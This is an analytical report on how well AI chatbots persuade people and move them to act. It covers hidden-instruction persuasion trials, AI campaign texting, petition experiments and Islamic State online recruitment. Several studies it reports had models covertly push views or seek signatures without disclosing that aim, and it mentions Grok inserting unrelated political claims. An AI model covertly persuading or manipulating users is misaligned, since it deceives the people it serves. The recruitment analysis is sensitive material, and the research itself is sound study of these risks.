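They chose basic income to give persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm views on it, politicians from both parties have endorsed similar ideas, and people often talk to chatbots about money and work. Abortion came up in only 0.04 percent of conversations and immigration in 0.3 percent, so the chatbot would have had almost no opportunities to persuade people on either topic.

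The researchers had expected nearly everyone to see at least one mention of basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. For all three groups, they then added an economics story to the chatbot's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page. By the end, 60 percent had seen a mention. The chatbot had raised basic income in about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations.

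| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical number of words about basic income per conversation | 54 | 212 |
| When the researchers measured attitudes | End of the eight weeks | Right after the conversation |

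Dividing a change by the standard deviation makes results from different questionnaires comparable. The open conversation had about ten times the effect of the hidden persuasion. The 21-point figure counts neutral answers as votes against the payment, so a supporter who became neutral counts as having changed sides. Given the sample size, the true effect behind the one-point figure could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected no effect.

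### Why the gap is so wide

With a hidden instruction, the chatbot could persuade people without saying it was trying to, once they had a reason to discuss the topic. Earlier in the study, the researchers used a similar instruction to make it speak well of social media and paid people to discuss that subject with it. Their attitudes shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

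Much of the gap comes from people who never heard the argument. The instruction raised the share of participants who heard it at least once by 51 percentage points. Adjusting for exposure doubles the estimated effect on those who did hear it to 0.068, which is less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Missed exposure therefore explains a factor of about two, and the remaining factor of about five must come from something else.

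Timing explains part of the difference between the open and hidden effects. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation within minutes, while participants might have last seen a hidden argument weeks before the final survey. If the open effect had faded as much in a month as the effect of the GPT-4o conversations did in the British experiments, about 0.14 would have been left, four times the hidden effect. The hidden effect was 0.099 among the quarter of participants who had an opening for basic income in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had one within the last week. These participants were not chosen at random, so the figures are only suggestive, but they fit with passing mentions having a short-lived effect.

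The brevity of the mentions probably matters as much. In the British experiments, chatbots persuaded people by packing conversations with facts, and a sentence or two about basic income at the end of an answer about household budgets can't hold many. More frequent mentions didn't make up for this. The third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had more than twice as many conversations with persuasive mentions as the bottom third, but were no more persuaded.

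A company that wanted a larger effect would need its chatbot to raise politics more often or argue at greater length, and users would be more likely to notice. Even in this trial, people in the hidden-persuasion group were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Their trust in the chatbot and their use of it over the eight weeks did not change measurably, so the company would lose little business at first.

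Velez and colleagues point out that some conditions of their trial inflated the effect and others reduced it. Paying participants for ten conversations a week gave the chatbot more chances to persuade them than it would normally have, and attitudes to basic income are easier to change than attitudes to a famous candidate. But the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions and did not post-train it for persuasion, a step that had made models considerably more effective in the British experiments. They also skipped a survey planned for four weeks after the trial because the effect was so small, so nobody knows how long it lasts.

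Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites a calculation consistent with this, in which persuading one voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with about $100 by traditional campaign methods. That saving is much smaller than the fall in the price of writing a message would suggest.

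### Advertising and texting in the 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections of November 2026 were the first in which American campaigns used generative AI on a large scale. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle, and about 90 percent of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republicans, according to Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. The Republicans then lost heavily. Republican strategists say campaigns are still learning how to use the technology, according to Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*.

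These ads are a poor test of the results from the persuasion experiments. As with any other ad, viewers can't argue with an AI-generated one or ask it questions. Its main advantage is that it costs less to make, but the $187 million was spent on showing the ads to people. Chatbots that text voters are much closer to what the experiments tested.

Several campaigns tried using AI chatbots to text voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a West Virginia Democrat, Ace Parsi, who called himself "personally pretty against AI" but decided to use one. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, a person nearly always writes the opening text and the AI takes over if the voter replies. Most voters don't reply. In one campaign, 1.7 percent of the targeted voters responded, according to a CBS News figure quoted in Tadepalli's *Where is all the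 AI persuasion?* (2026). Between 10 and 20 percent of those who responded kept texting with the chatbot for an hour or more.

If a campaign texted a million voters and got the same response, about 17,000 would reply, and between 1,700 and 3,400 would continue the conversation for an hour. If one in five of these changed sides, roughly the share who did so after the open conversation about basic income, the campaign would gain between 340 and 680 votes. This estimate is generous, because views on basic income are easier to change than a choice between candidates, and some of the people who reply will already support the campaign.

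Other figures are similar. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal judge Chris Taylor had an AI assistant text more than 1.1 million people it had identified as undecided. Just over 10,000 responded, or about 0.9 percent, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Taylor won easily, so the texts are very unlikely to have decided the result. Marty Santalucia, a partner at a firm that sells AI texting to campaigns, told NPR that 5 to 10 percent of people respond. But he also said that his firm had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts.

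One problem is that voters already dislike political texts. A woman in Cleveland told NPR that she received up to five a day and could not tell who had sent them. Jessica Alter, a Democratic technology adviser, doubted that AI could rescue a channel people hate.

An extremist recruiter might be content with the same response, since the few people willing to talk to a stranger's chatbot for an hour are the ones worth finding. Nobody has shown that these people are closer to violence than the rest, and most of them probably aren't. But low attention hinders mass persuasion much more than it hinders finding a handful of recruits.

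### Why an election result proves little

The Republican defeat is weak evidence that AI persuasion doesn't work, mainly because nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the ads. A president's party usually loses ground in midterm elections, and a party that expects to lose may well spend more on advertising. A Republican victory would have been equally weak evidence that the ads worked.

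Tadepalli argues, more convincingly, that if AI messages had changed many minds late in the campaign, the party sending most of them should have beaten its polls. Instead, polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. But an ad that ran for months would also have changed the polls, so its effect might not appear as a polling error. Pollsters can also misjudge who will turn out, and a four-point error from other causes could easily hide a one-point effect from AI. Still, the result makes very large effects unlikely. If AI ads had moved voters by close to the ten points that conversations did on policy issues, the party that paid for nine-tenths of the ads probably would not have lost so badly.

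The spending figures are also uncertain. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) describes its totals as an undercount. The researchers found AI-generated ads by following news reports, searching for disclaimers and looking for AI visuals, so they would have missed an ad that had no disclaimer and visuals so realistic that nobody noticed them. Campaigns may also keep quiet about their most effective methods. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025), the Trump campaign appeared in 2016 to be neglecting data and falling behind on advertising, but it later emerged that it had relied heavily on digital ads and voters' social media data. The most important uses of AI in 2026 may similarly take a year or more to become public.

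Foreign influence operations have faced the same problem of attention. In the data that Budak and colleagues reviewed, one percent of Twitter users accounted for 70 percent of exposures to Russian posts around the 2016 election, each seeing, on average, about 230 times as many as other users did. Showing the same person more posts does not increase R, so an operation with an enormous number of total views can have a small effective reach. If its heaviest viewers are also strong partisans, as people who follow many political accounts often are, few of their votes could be changed.

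AI hasn't obviously solved covert operators' problem of reaching an audience. Tadepalli notes that in OpenAI's first report on influence operations that used its models, none of the five operations scored above two on a six-point scale of how far their content spread. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But these are only the operations OpenAI caught, and a more careful one may have escaped notice.

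### When a small effect would still matter

A one-point effect is enough to change a close result. If three million people vote in a state and 15 percent of them use a chatbot to learn about the candidates, the chatbot reaches 450,000 voters. If it moves one in a hundred of them from one candidate to the other, those 4,500 switches reverse any margin below 9,000 votes, or 0.3 percent of the total. Most elections aren't that close, but some are, and Velez and colleagues accept that effects as small as theirs could matter in such a race. They also expect a chatbot to have less influence on a high-profile election than on basic income, so their one-point estimate is probably too high for a vote between two well-known candidates. That estimate is also uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero.

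A campaign has to buy attention or interrupt people, and rival campaigns can do the same. A company that runs a popular chatbot already has its users' attention, and its rivals can't reply inside the same conversation. The eight-week trial was designed with such a company in mind, and it found that quietly changing the chatbot's instructions had little effect. A cruder attempt would probably be noticed. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok started inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball, and newspapers soon reported it.

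But the trial tested only one of the methods a company could use. A company could also train the model to be more persuasive, have it draw on biased sources, or slant its answers when users ask about politics. With slanted answers, the model wouldn't need to find an opening to raise the subject. In the last week of September 2026, about 5.75 percent of US conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, touched on politics or social issues. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would raise such a subject roughly every twelve days. People who follow politics closely probably ask most of these questions, though, and their views are the hardest to change.

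A company that does any of this leaves evidence in what its chatbot writes. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could regularly ask a chatbot the same questions and check whether its answers become more political. A slant spread thinly over many topics would be harder to spot, but it would also have to appear in many more answers.

Low exposure might not last either. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) describes a May 2026 Change Research poll of 1,892 people, in which 15 percent said they were likely to use an AI chatbot to learn about that year's candidates, compared with 68 percent for news articles and 53 percent for social media. According to WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026), canvassers have already noticed that voters who used to ask them about something they had seen on social media now tell them what ChatGPT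 said.

More use of chatbots won't necessarily bring more persuasion. The trial's participants already had ten or more conversations in most weeks, and those who heard the argument more often were no more persuaded. For persuasion to increase, exposure would have to grow in conversations where people want to discuss politics and are willing to read a long answer. A biased chatbot has its clearest chance to persuade when a user asks how to vote. In that September week, about five weeks before the midterms, such requests made up roughly one in 10,000 US conversations with Claude.

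## The petition experiment, where AI moved people to act without changing their minds most

The persuasion trials measured people's opinions. That is nearly enough to test the majority model, because people whose opinions change can vote accordingly with little effort. Testing the fringe model requires evidence about action. The most direct comparison of opinion and action comes from the petition experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, which measured both what people thought of a cause and whether they signed.

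### Signing with a real name

The researchers ran one experiment with 8,000 people in September 2025 and another with 9,950 in March 2026. Because 3,171 people took part in both, the experiments included 14,779 British adults in total. The researchers preregistered both experiments, putting their main analyses on record before collecting the data. Each experiment used eight petitions from British campaign groups, with ten different petitions across the two. One, from the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, called for action to stop the risk of nuclear war. Others asked for a fairer voting system, an end to the suffering of mother pigs, and the right to work for people seeking asylum.

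Participants rated their support for a petition and the organization behind it on seven-point scales before and after a conversation with an AI. The researchers randomly assigned about a fifth of them to a control group, which discussed an unrelated topic such as recycling or antibiotics. The rest talked to a leading model of the time, such as GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4.6, that was told to get them to sign without revealing this aim. In the first experiment, conversations averaged about five exchanges and typically took seven minutes.

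Everyone, including the control group, then had the chance to sign. Signing meant going to a separate web page, entering a first and last name and email address, agreeing to receive emails from the organization and clicking a button. The researchers counted only people who completed every step, not those who agreed to sign but gave up on the form.

In the first experiment, people who had talked to the persuading AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than the control group. In the second, the difference was 19.7 points, or about one extra signature for every five conversations. Participants in the first experiment could also donate part of a bonus worth between 50p and £4, and those who had talked to the persuading AI gave 8p more on average. When participants could move money to a different charity at the end, this group was 11.3 points more likely to leave it with the petition's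 sponsor.

The second experiment tested strategies designed to produce action, but those strategies explain less than half of the rise from 12.8 to 19.7 points. One set of instructions was used in both experiments, and it raised signing by about 12 points in 2025 and 16 in 2026. Newer models, two different petitions or a different mix of participants must account for that difference.

### Changing minds and collecting signatures

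The first experiment tested 15 versions of the persuading chatbot, using five models with three kinds of instructions each. If people acted because the chatbot had changed their minds, the versions that raised support for a petition the most should also have collected the most signatures. They did not, and the same was true of the eight strategies in the second experiment. The table gives correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

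| Correlation across versions of the chatbot | First experiment (15 versions) | Second experiment (8 strategies) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on support and effect on signing | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| How much people said they learned and effect on support | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| How much people said they learned and effect on signing | −0.15 | −0.16 |

As in the larger British trials, giving people facts changed their minds, but it did little extra to get them to sign. In the first experiment, telling the model to give information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a mix of other instructions. Signing rose by about 12 and 13 points, respectively.

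The eight strategies in the second experiment came from research on what gets people to act. One stirred up empathy and outrage, and another had people imagine how they would regret doing nothing. A third helped them plan when and how they would act. A fourth told them they were the sort of person who turns values into action, and a fifth led them from shared values through small verbal commitments to a pledge. The sixth gave facts about the issue, and the seventh gave facts about what one person's action would achieve. The eighth let the model choose freely among the others.

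All eight strategies raised signing compared with an unrelated conversation. The free choice did best, raising it by 23.7 points, followed by planning at 21.2 and small commitments at 20.6. Facts about the issue came last, at 16.2. The gap between the best and worst strategies was 7.5 points, less than half the worst strategy's effect. The effects on support varied far more, from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, and some strategies produced no detectable change. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle to moving people to act may be getting them into the conversation. If they are right, a recruiter would need no special skill in writing instructions.

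The missing correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5 with 15 versions, and between about −0.6 and 0.8 with eight strategies. The strategies also differed little in the signatures they collected, which left little variation for attitudes to explain, and chance alone would produce roughly a third of that variation. The learning results are stronger evidence, because the same small sets of versions revealed a very strong link between learning and support, so a similarly strong link between learning and signing would probably have appeared too. Hackenburg and colleagues explored these relationships in the first experiment, then preregistered them for the second and got the same pattern.

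These correlations also compare versions of a chatbot, not individual people. The version best at changing minds is not reliably the best at getting signatures, but the people whose minds changed may still be the ones who signed.

### Who changed and who signed

Opinions moved mainly among non-supporters, while the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters, so the people who changed their minds seem mostly to have been different from those who signed. In the first experiment, only people who scored above 5 on the seven-point scale counted as supporters, so someone who mildly favored the petition counted as a non-supporter.

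Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether the attitude result arose because people who already rated a petition 7 out of 7 could not go higher, and concluded that it did not. That limit could not explain the signatures either, since supporters and non-supporters saw the same form.

A better explanation is that people who already agree are easier to move to act, even though their opinions have little room to change. An opponent who softens by a point still has no reason to sign, while a person who starts at 6 already believes trees deserve protection and needs only a reason to spend a minute on a form today. A pollster who interviewed only the supporters would see almost no change in their opinions and might conclude that the chatbot had failed.

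The researchers had not committed in advance to splitting the results by prior support, so this finding is exploratory. Patterns found this way often fail to replicate, and nobody has yet repeated the experiment with the split as the main question. The best reason to take the finding seriously is that decades of research on election campaigns have found similar patterns.

### What campaigns know about voters

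Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own, most of which sent canvassers to American voters' doors. Their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact on whom people vote for in a general election was zero. Contact made months before the election changed some minds, but the effect faded before election day, and the same methods usually stopped working as the vote approached. Lasting effects were rare and appeared only when a candidate took unusually unpopular positions and the opposing campaign spent heavily on finding the voters who might care.

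Persuasion worked in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't use party labels to choose a side. Most of the petitions are more like ballot measures than contests between two parties, so the change in attitudes does not contradict Kalla and Broockman.

Campaigns do better at getting people to vote. Ryan Enos and Anthony Fowler estimated that the 2012 presidential campaigns raised turnout in the most heavily targeted states by seven to eight percentage points, according to an extract in The Monkey Cage (2015). They compared states that shared a television market, which helps separate the effects of advertising and ground campaigning, and attributed most of the increase to traditional ground campaigning.

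Turnout drives also work best on people who were likely to vote anyway. According to a 2014 LSE summary of an analysis that pooled many such experiments, one drive raised turnout by only about two percentage points among the people least likely to vote, and by more among frequent voters. On average, the drives widened the gap in turnout between habitual voters and everyone else.

Arceneaux and Nickerson offer an explanation in *Who Is Mobilized to Vote?*, a reanalysis of 11 field experiments. In their model, a reminder works only on people who are nearly indifferent between voting and staying home. Who those people are depends on how much interest the election arouses. People who rarely vote are clearly inclined to stay home in a quiet local contest but nearly indifferent in a presidential race, so campaigns can mobilize them only when turnout is high.

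If violence works like voting in this respect, f in the fringe formula rises and falls with events, and a message that nobody acts on in a calm month could move people to act after a killing or during a war. No experiment has tested this analogy.

Kalla and Broockman's results also suggest why asking for a specific act matters. They found no clear evidence that contact meant to persuade voters increased turnout among a candidate's supporters, whereas the petition chatbots urged participants to do one thing they could finish within minutes. Some of the chatbots' effect may come from drawing attention to the petition for seven minutes. The control group talked about recycling, and neither experiment included a group that got a plain reminder.

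### How far a petition is from an attack

The researchers paid participants to hold the conversations, and the eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues showed that much of an effect on opinion can vanish when people aren't paid to do so. That trial measured attitudes, so there is no matching figure for action. The loss may be smaller among supporters of a cause, who are probably more willing than other people to talk to a chatbot that promotes it.

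The acts were also easy, legal and respectable. The first experiment included one tedious task, in which participants could click the screen up to 100 times to earn the organization 3p a click. The persuaded group made 2.3 more clicks on average than the control group, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out the petition on child poverty. Clicks and signatures are only loosely comparable, but the result gives no sign that the effect on signing carries over to acts that take more effort.

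Supporters who haven't signed a petition may not have heard of it. People who sympathize with a violent movement but haven't acted usually have stronger reasons, such as conscience, fear of prison, family, or not knowing how. A friendly seven-minute conversation that gets someone to sign a petition may do nothing to overcome those. But a tiny effect is enough for the fringe model. If a chatbot led one sympathizer in 10,000 to violence, an experiment with 18,000 ordinary adults would have almost no chance of detecting it, even if an ethics board approved the experiment.

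The effect may not last, either. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed up on their fundraising trial, in which AI had raised more for charity than professional canvassers. About four and a half months later, they gave participants a new £1 bonus and asked again how much they would donate. Neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect. In the same project, AI's effect on opinions shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months.

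### Whether cheap acts lead to costly ones

A signature would matter more to the fringe model if it made people more likely to take a harder next step. The petition organizations can at least ask people to do more, since they have each signer's email address. McCauley and Moskalenko also describe how people sometimes slide into militant groups through small favors. But the opposite theory, often called slacktivism, is that a token gesture satisfies people's wish to feel they have helped, so they then do less.

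A review by Greijdanus, de Matos Fernandes and colleagues (2020), *The psychology of online activism and social movements*, found mixed evidence for slacktivism. *The slacktivism crossroad* uses data that tracked the same people in Spain over time, and finds that online participation led to more political engagement offline. Motive may matter too. *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?* distinguishes people who want to help from people who want to look good, for whom a public gesture may be enough. Signing a petition alone at a computer offers little chance to show off, which favors the view that signing leads to further action.

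All of this concerns one legal act leading to another, and the step to violence looks different. *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization*, a systematic review, reports that research using the two-pyramids model has found that different factors predict activism and radicalism. *Youth, personality and collective victimhood distinguish support for radical climate action*, a recent example, surveyed 1,427 supporters of climate action three times over a year. Moral conviction, anger and a sense of belonging to the group predicted intentions to take part in conventional activism, but predicted intentions to take radical action weakly or not at all. The strongest predictor of radical intentions was the belief that people on one's own side had suffered more than their opponents. Few of the people who held these intentions will have acted on them.

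Self-reported behavior in Hong Kong also counts against a simple ladder from legal activism to violence. *Hong Kong Adolescents’ Participation in Political Activities* sorts about 2,000 adolescents into four groups, two of which had taken part in legal politics to a similarly high degree. In one of these, with 262 members, 71 percent had joined protests involving violent confrontations with the police or pro-police groups. The other, with 342 members, had mostly stayed out of violence. Legal activism therefore did not distinguish the two groups, and a single survey cannot show whether it came before or after violence. Young people's views on violence can also soften. *Away from violence* (Miconi, Zambelli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 574 Canadian high school students twice, a year apart, and found movement both towards and away from support for violence. But it could match fewer than half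 of the second survey's respondents to their earlier answers, so the size of the movement is uncertain.

The best evidence that one political act can cause another comes from *Persistent Political Engagement*, a randomized experiment with 849 students at a Hong Kong university. Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2021) offered some of them 350 Hong Kong dollars to help estimate the size of the crowd at the city's July 1 march in 2017, a legal and peaceful protest against authoritarian rule. The offer raised attendance by roughly ten percentage points, from about 1 percent among the other students. A year later, with no payment, students who had received the offer were still about five points more likely to march.

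The researchers had also varied how many students in the same subject and year got the offer. This made no difference in 2017. In 2018, the offer raised attendance by about eight points among students when three-quarters of their classmates in the study had also received it, but not when almost none had. Students from the heavily invited classes were also more likely to carry out a plan to march and had made more politically active friends. Changes in their political opinions did not clearly explain the result, although the estimates were imprecise.

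A chatbot that recruits people one at a time, in private, resembles the classes where a single student got the offer. It might get a sympathizer to act once and never again. If it also introduced its recruits to one another, it would be more like the classes where the effect lasted.

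## How the Islamic State recruited a small minority

The petition experiments tested whether AI could get people to do something legal that took a minute. The best-documented attempt to move a small minority to dangerous action is the recruitment campaign of the Islamic State, a jihadist group also known as ISIS or ISIL. The group seized the Iraqi city of Mosul and declared a caliphate in June 2014, and it lost its last territory in Syria in March 2019. Between about 2013 and 2017, its supporters used social media to urge people abroad to move to the caliphate or, if they couldn't travel, to carry out attacks where they lived.

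### How many supported it and how many joined

Berger and Morgan (2015), in *The ISIS Twitter Census*, estimated that supporters used at least 46,000 Twitter accounts in the autumn of 2014. Their upper estimates ranged from 70,000 to 90,000, but they thought the true number was closer to 46,000. Some supporters ran several accounts, so there were fewer supporters than accounts. Three-quarters of the accounts used Arabic and almost one in five used English. Much of the group's success on Twitter came from 500 to 2,000 extremely active accounts, about 1 to 4 percent of the 46,000.

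Estimates of how many foreigners joined depend on whom they include. The United Nations' *Analysis and recommendations with regard to the global threat* (2015) reports more than 25,000 foreign fighters from more than 100 countries, including those with al-Qaeda's affiliates. Six countries had each produced more than 1,000 fighters and another 42 had each produced more than 100, according to UN Tribune's *Foreign Terrorist Fighters Come from More than 100 UN Member States* (2015). The UN Secretary-General's first report on the group later put the total at around 30,000, according to Sambira's *30,000 foreign terrorist fighters actively engaged with ISIL*.

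Higher totals include families. ICSR's *From Daesh to 'Diaspora'* (2018) counted 41,490 foreigners from 80 countries affiliated with the group in Iraq and Syria. A year later, Joana Cook and Gina Vale raised the estimate to between 44,279 and 52,808 in CTC Sentinel, a journal published at the US military academy at West Point. Up to 6,577 of these were minors, and in countries with good records about half of the minors had been born in the caliphate. That leaves roughly 38,000 to 46,000 adults, some of whom followed a spouse or were pressured to go.

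Most people in the countries where the group hoped to find support disliked it. *In nations with significant Muslim populations, much disdain for ISIS* (Poushter, 2015) reports on Pew Research Center surveys in 11 countries in spring 2015. No more than 15 percent of people in any of them viewed the group favorably. In Lebanon, almost everyone who gave an opinion had an unfavorable one. Nigeria was among the more sympathetic countries, where 14 percent of people overall and 20 percent of Muslims viewed the group favorably. In Pakistan, 62 percent gave no opinion, which could reflect indifference, caution or hidden support.

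A larger survey in 2016 covered 18,310 people, interviewed face to face in 12 Arab countries. According to Arab Center Washington DC's *Perceptions of ISIL in the Arab World*, 89 percent viewed the group negatively, 3 percent somewhat positively and 2 percent very positively. Some of that 2 percent may have been mainly expressing opposition to American military action. *Who Supports ISIL?* (2017), which analyzes the same survey, concludes that neither shared values nor religiosity explained the positive views.

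If the 12 countries had, for illustration, 200 million adults between them, the two percent with very positive views would number four million. Even if all 46,000 foreign adults who joined had come from that group, only about one in 90 of its members would have joined. Many recruits came from other countries. This comparison leaves out Iraqis and Syrians who joined at home, but it agrees with McCauley and Moskalenko's estimate that 99 percent of people with radical ideas never act.

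Average opinion was also a poor guide to the danger. In a 2014 telephone poll in seven Arab countries and among Syrian refugees, 11 percent viewed the Islamic State positively, according to the Arab Center for Research and Policy Studies' *A Majority of Arabs Oppose ISIL, Support Air strikes on the Group*. The share was 7 percent in the following year's survey, as Arab Center Washington DC's *Results in Brief* (2015) reports, and 5 percent in 2016. The polls used different methods and covered different countries, so the decline may be smaller than it looks. But thousands more foreigners joined during those years, which no one could have predicted from the polls.

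### From public posts to private conversations

In *Tailored Online Interventions* (CTC Sentinel, 2015), J. M. Berger, who co-wrote the Twitter study, described how supporters recruited Americans and Europeans. Until mid-2014, automated accounts posted propaganda in bulk and attached it to unrelated popular topics, so people saw it without looking for it. This became harder once Facebook, YouTube and later Twitter began suspending accounts. But people often first became curious through news coverage, so the group depended less on its own broadcasts to attract them.

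Supporters then looked for receptive people in online communities and made themselves easy for curious people to find. They surrounded a promising recruit with a small circle of people who were available day and night. When contact got past the first stage, the circle usually included at least one person formally connected to the Islamic State, and often four or five. Its members encouraged the recruit to distrust outsiders, including other Muslims, and moved the conversation to encrypted apps. Eventually they tried to work out what the recruit was most willing to do.

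Recruiters might ask a supporter only to spread propaganda. They generally preferred emigration to attacks, because the caliphate wanted professionals and families as well as fighters. They encouraged terrorism at home mainly among people who could not travel. If they doubted someone's sincerity, they may have steered that person towards a solitary attack, which put the rest of the network at less risk.

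Most people who posted in support of the group never did anything more. In 2015, Berger estimated that the group had at least about 40,000 active supporter accounts, of which perhaps 2,000 posted mainly in English. By the time he wrote, the United States had arrested at least 60 people that year for crimes in support of the group. Berger's *Step-by-Step Online CVE* (countering violent extremism) attributes part of the group's success to volume, because social media let it search through more people than ever for the few who would act. In the fringe formula, recruiters could therefore succeed without increasing f, the share of people near action. They only had to find those people and then spend time raising p, the chance that each one acted.

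Berger worked from public posts and court documents, which show the later, private steps only when someone is arrested. His sequence is therefore most reliable for the early stages, and it provides little evidence of how often recruiters failed.

Outsiders could see part of the process in some cases, including the May 2015 attack by two gunmen on a contest for drawings of the Prophet Muhammad in Garland, Texas. One of the gunmen, Elton Simpson, had been in touch with many Islamic State supporters, including fighters in Syria, and had asked one supporter to interpret a dream. Other people had been posting angrily about the contest for weeks, and anti-Muslim accounts taunted Simpson days before the attack. One account that called for violence at the event belonged to an American who was only pretending to support the group and was later arrested. Nobody has shown that this impostor influenced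 Simpson, but recruits evidently couldn't always tell a real supporter from a fake one.

### A staircase and three pillars

In *The Staircase to Terrorism* (2005), the psychologist Fathali Moghaddam compared radicalization to climbing a building in which each floor holds fewer people than the one below. Everyone starts on the ground floor, where people judge whether society treats them fairly. Those who feel wronged climb to the first floor and look for ways to improve their situation. If they find none, they climb to the second, where leaders direct their anger at an outside enemy. On the third, they come to accept a terrorist group's morality, often hiding this from family and friends. On the fourth, they join the group and divide the world into us and them. The few who reach the fifth learn to overcome their reluctance to kill, then carry out an attack.

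Islamic State recruitment fits parts of this account well. Videos of Western bombing appealed to a sense of injustice and identified the enemy responsible. Recruiters' advice to avoid outsiders helped people lead a double life. The caliphate also offered what people on the first floor were looking for, such as a home, a marriage or a respected position. In Moghaddam's model, people who find a way to improve their lives stop climbing, but here the offer itself brought them into a violent group.

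The order of the floors fits less well. Some people opened a new account and immediately asked recruiters for private contact, and others moved to Syria because their husbands or parents did. Lygre, Eid and colleagues (2011) reviewed the research on Moghaddam's model and found evidence for most of the psychological processes he described, but not for the transitions from one floor to the next. The staircase is therefore more useful for listing what can happen than for predicting who will attack next.

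In *The Three Pillars of Radicalization* (2019), Arie Kruglanski, Jocelyn Bélanger and Rohan Gunaratna attribute radicalization to needs, narratives and networks, with no fixed sequence. The need is the wish to matter, which becomes stronger when people are humiliated, fear humiliation, or see a chance of glory. According to the narrative, fighting for a cause will earn them respect. The network consists of people whose opinions they value, who vouch for the narrative and admire those who act on it.

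All three were present in Simpson's case. The contest insulted something he held sacred, Islamic State ideology presented violence as the way to defend it, and a circle of online supporters approved. For someone who felt unimportant in Europe, the caliphate could supply all three without an insult, by offering the hope of being somebody, a religious duty to emigrate, and friends who had already gone.

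*Quest for Significance and Violent Extremism* (Jasko, LaFree and Kruglanski, 2017) tested parts of the theory on 1,496 people who had committed ideologically motivated crimes in the United States. Those who had suffered economic or social setbacks were more likely to have used violence, as were those with radicalized people in their social circle. But because everyone in the sample had already broken the law for a cause, the study can't explain why millions of other people have setbacks and never commit such a crime. A wish to matter is also too common to identify the dangerous ones.

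The two models suggest different uses for AI. In the staircase model, propaganda can move people up at several points, so content that is easier to produce might help recruiters at each of them. In the three-pillars model, needs and narratives were already plentiful, but isolated sympathizers lacked a network. If that model is right, AI would matter most where it could stand in for people.

### What the videos did to support

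The Islamic State became notorious for films of beheadings. *Studying the Impact of ISIS Propaganda Campaigns* (Mitts, Phillips and Walter, 2022) measured how the group's Twitter followers responded to its propaganda in 2015 and 2016. A longer version appears in Phillips's *Essays on Extremist Media Strategies and Radicalization* (2022).

The researchers collected 1,557 official releases, about 90 percent of them audio or video. Software transcribed the speech and recognized objects such as weapons and rubble. For each release they could trace on Twitter, the researchers identified the accounts that had shared it and those accounts' followers. They compared these followers with other Islamic State followers who had expressed similar sympathy for the group in the previous week but did not follow the accounts that shared the release. A program trained on 30,000 hand-labeled tweets rated more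 than five million posts for support for the group. The researchers then compared support on the day before each release with support on the day after.

| Content of the release | Change in followers' pro-Islamic State posts |
|---|---|
| All releases together | Up about 2.5 percent |
| Grievances, such as Western attacks on Muslims | Up about 11 percent |
| Public services, marriage and family life | Up about 9 percent |
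| Comradeship among fighters | Up more than 13 percent |
| Brutal violence, all followers | Down |
| Brutal violence, the most supportive quarter of followers | Up |

Scenes of soldiers and artillery increased support, while violence against people reduced it. Messages about grievances or comradeship also reduced support when they appeared in videos with many violent scenes. Followers who had already seen a lot of brutality no longer responded positively to the gentler material. The most supportive followers, however, responded enthusiastically to violent videos, especially if they had seen many before.

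The beheading videos would look like a mistake if judged only by their average effect. Phillips discusses the possibility that the group used brutality to pick out its most zealous followers, even if this repelled the rest. The results fit this theory but don't show that the group intended this. The group may also have meant the videos to frighten enemies or attract press coverage, which often first drew people's interest.

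Followers who posted more about the group did not necessarily come closer to joining it. In the week before each release, the most supportive tenth of followers wrote about 78 percent of pro-Islamic State posts, so a few prolific users could account for much of the change. The researchers could trace only about a third of the releases on Twitter, which was deleting accounts at the time, and they couldn't tell who had watched a video. Some followers may have posted less after a beheading because they feared the police rather than because they had changed their minds.

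Columbia Magazine's *How ISIS Really Recruits its Members* reports that Tamar Mitts, one of the researchers, worried about videos about homes and friendship, the kind most of the group's followers liked. These stayed online longer because companies' software was good at spotting knives, blood and flames.

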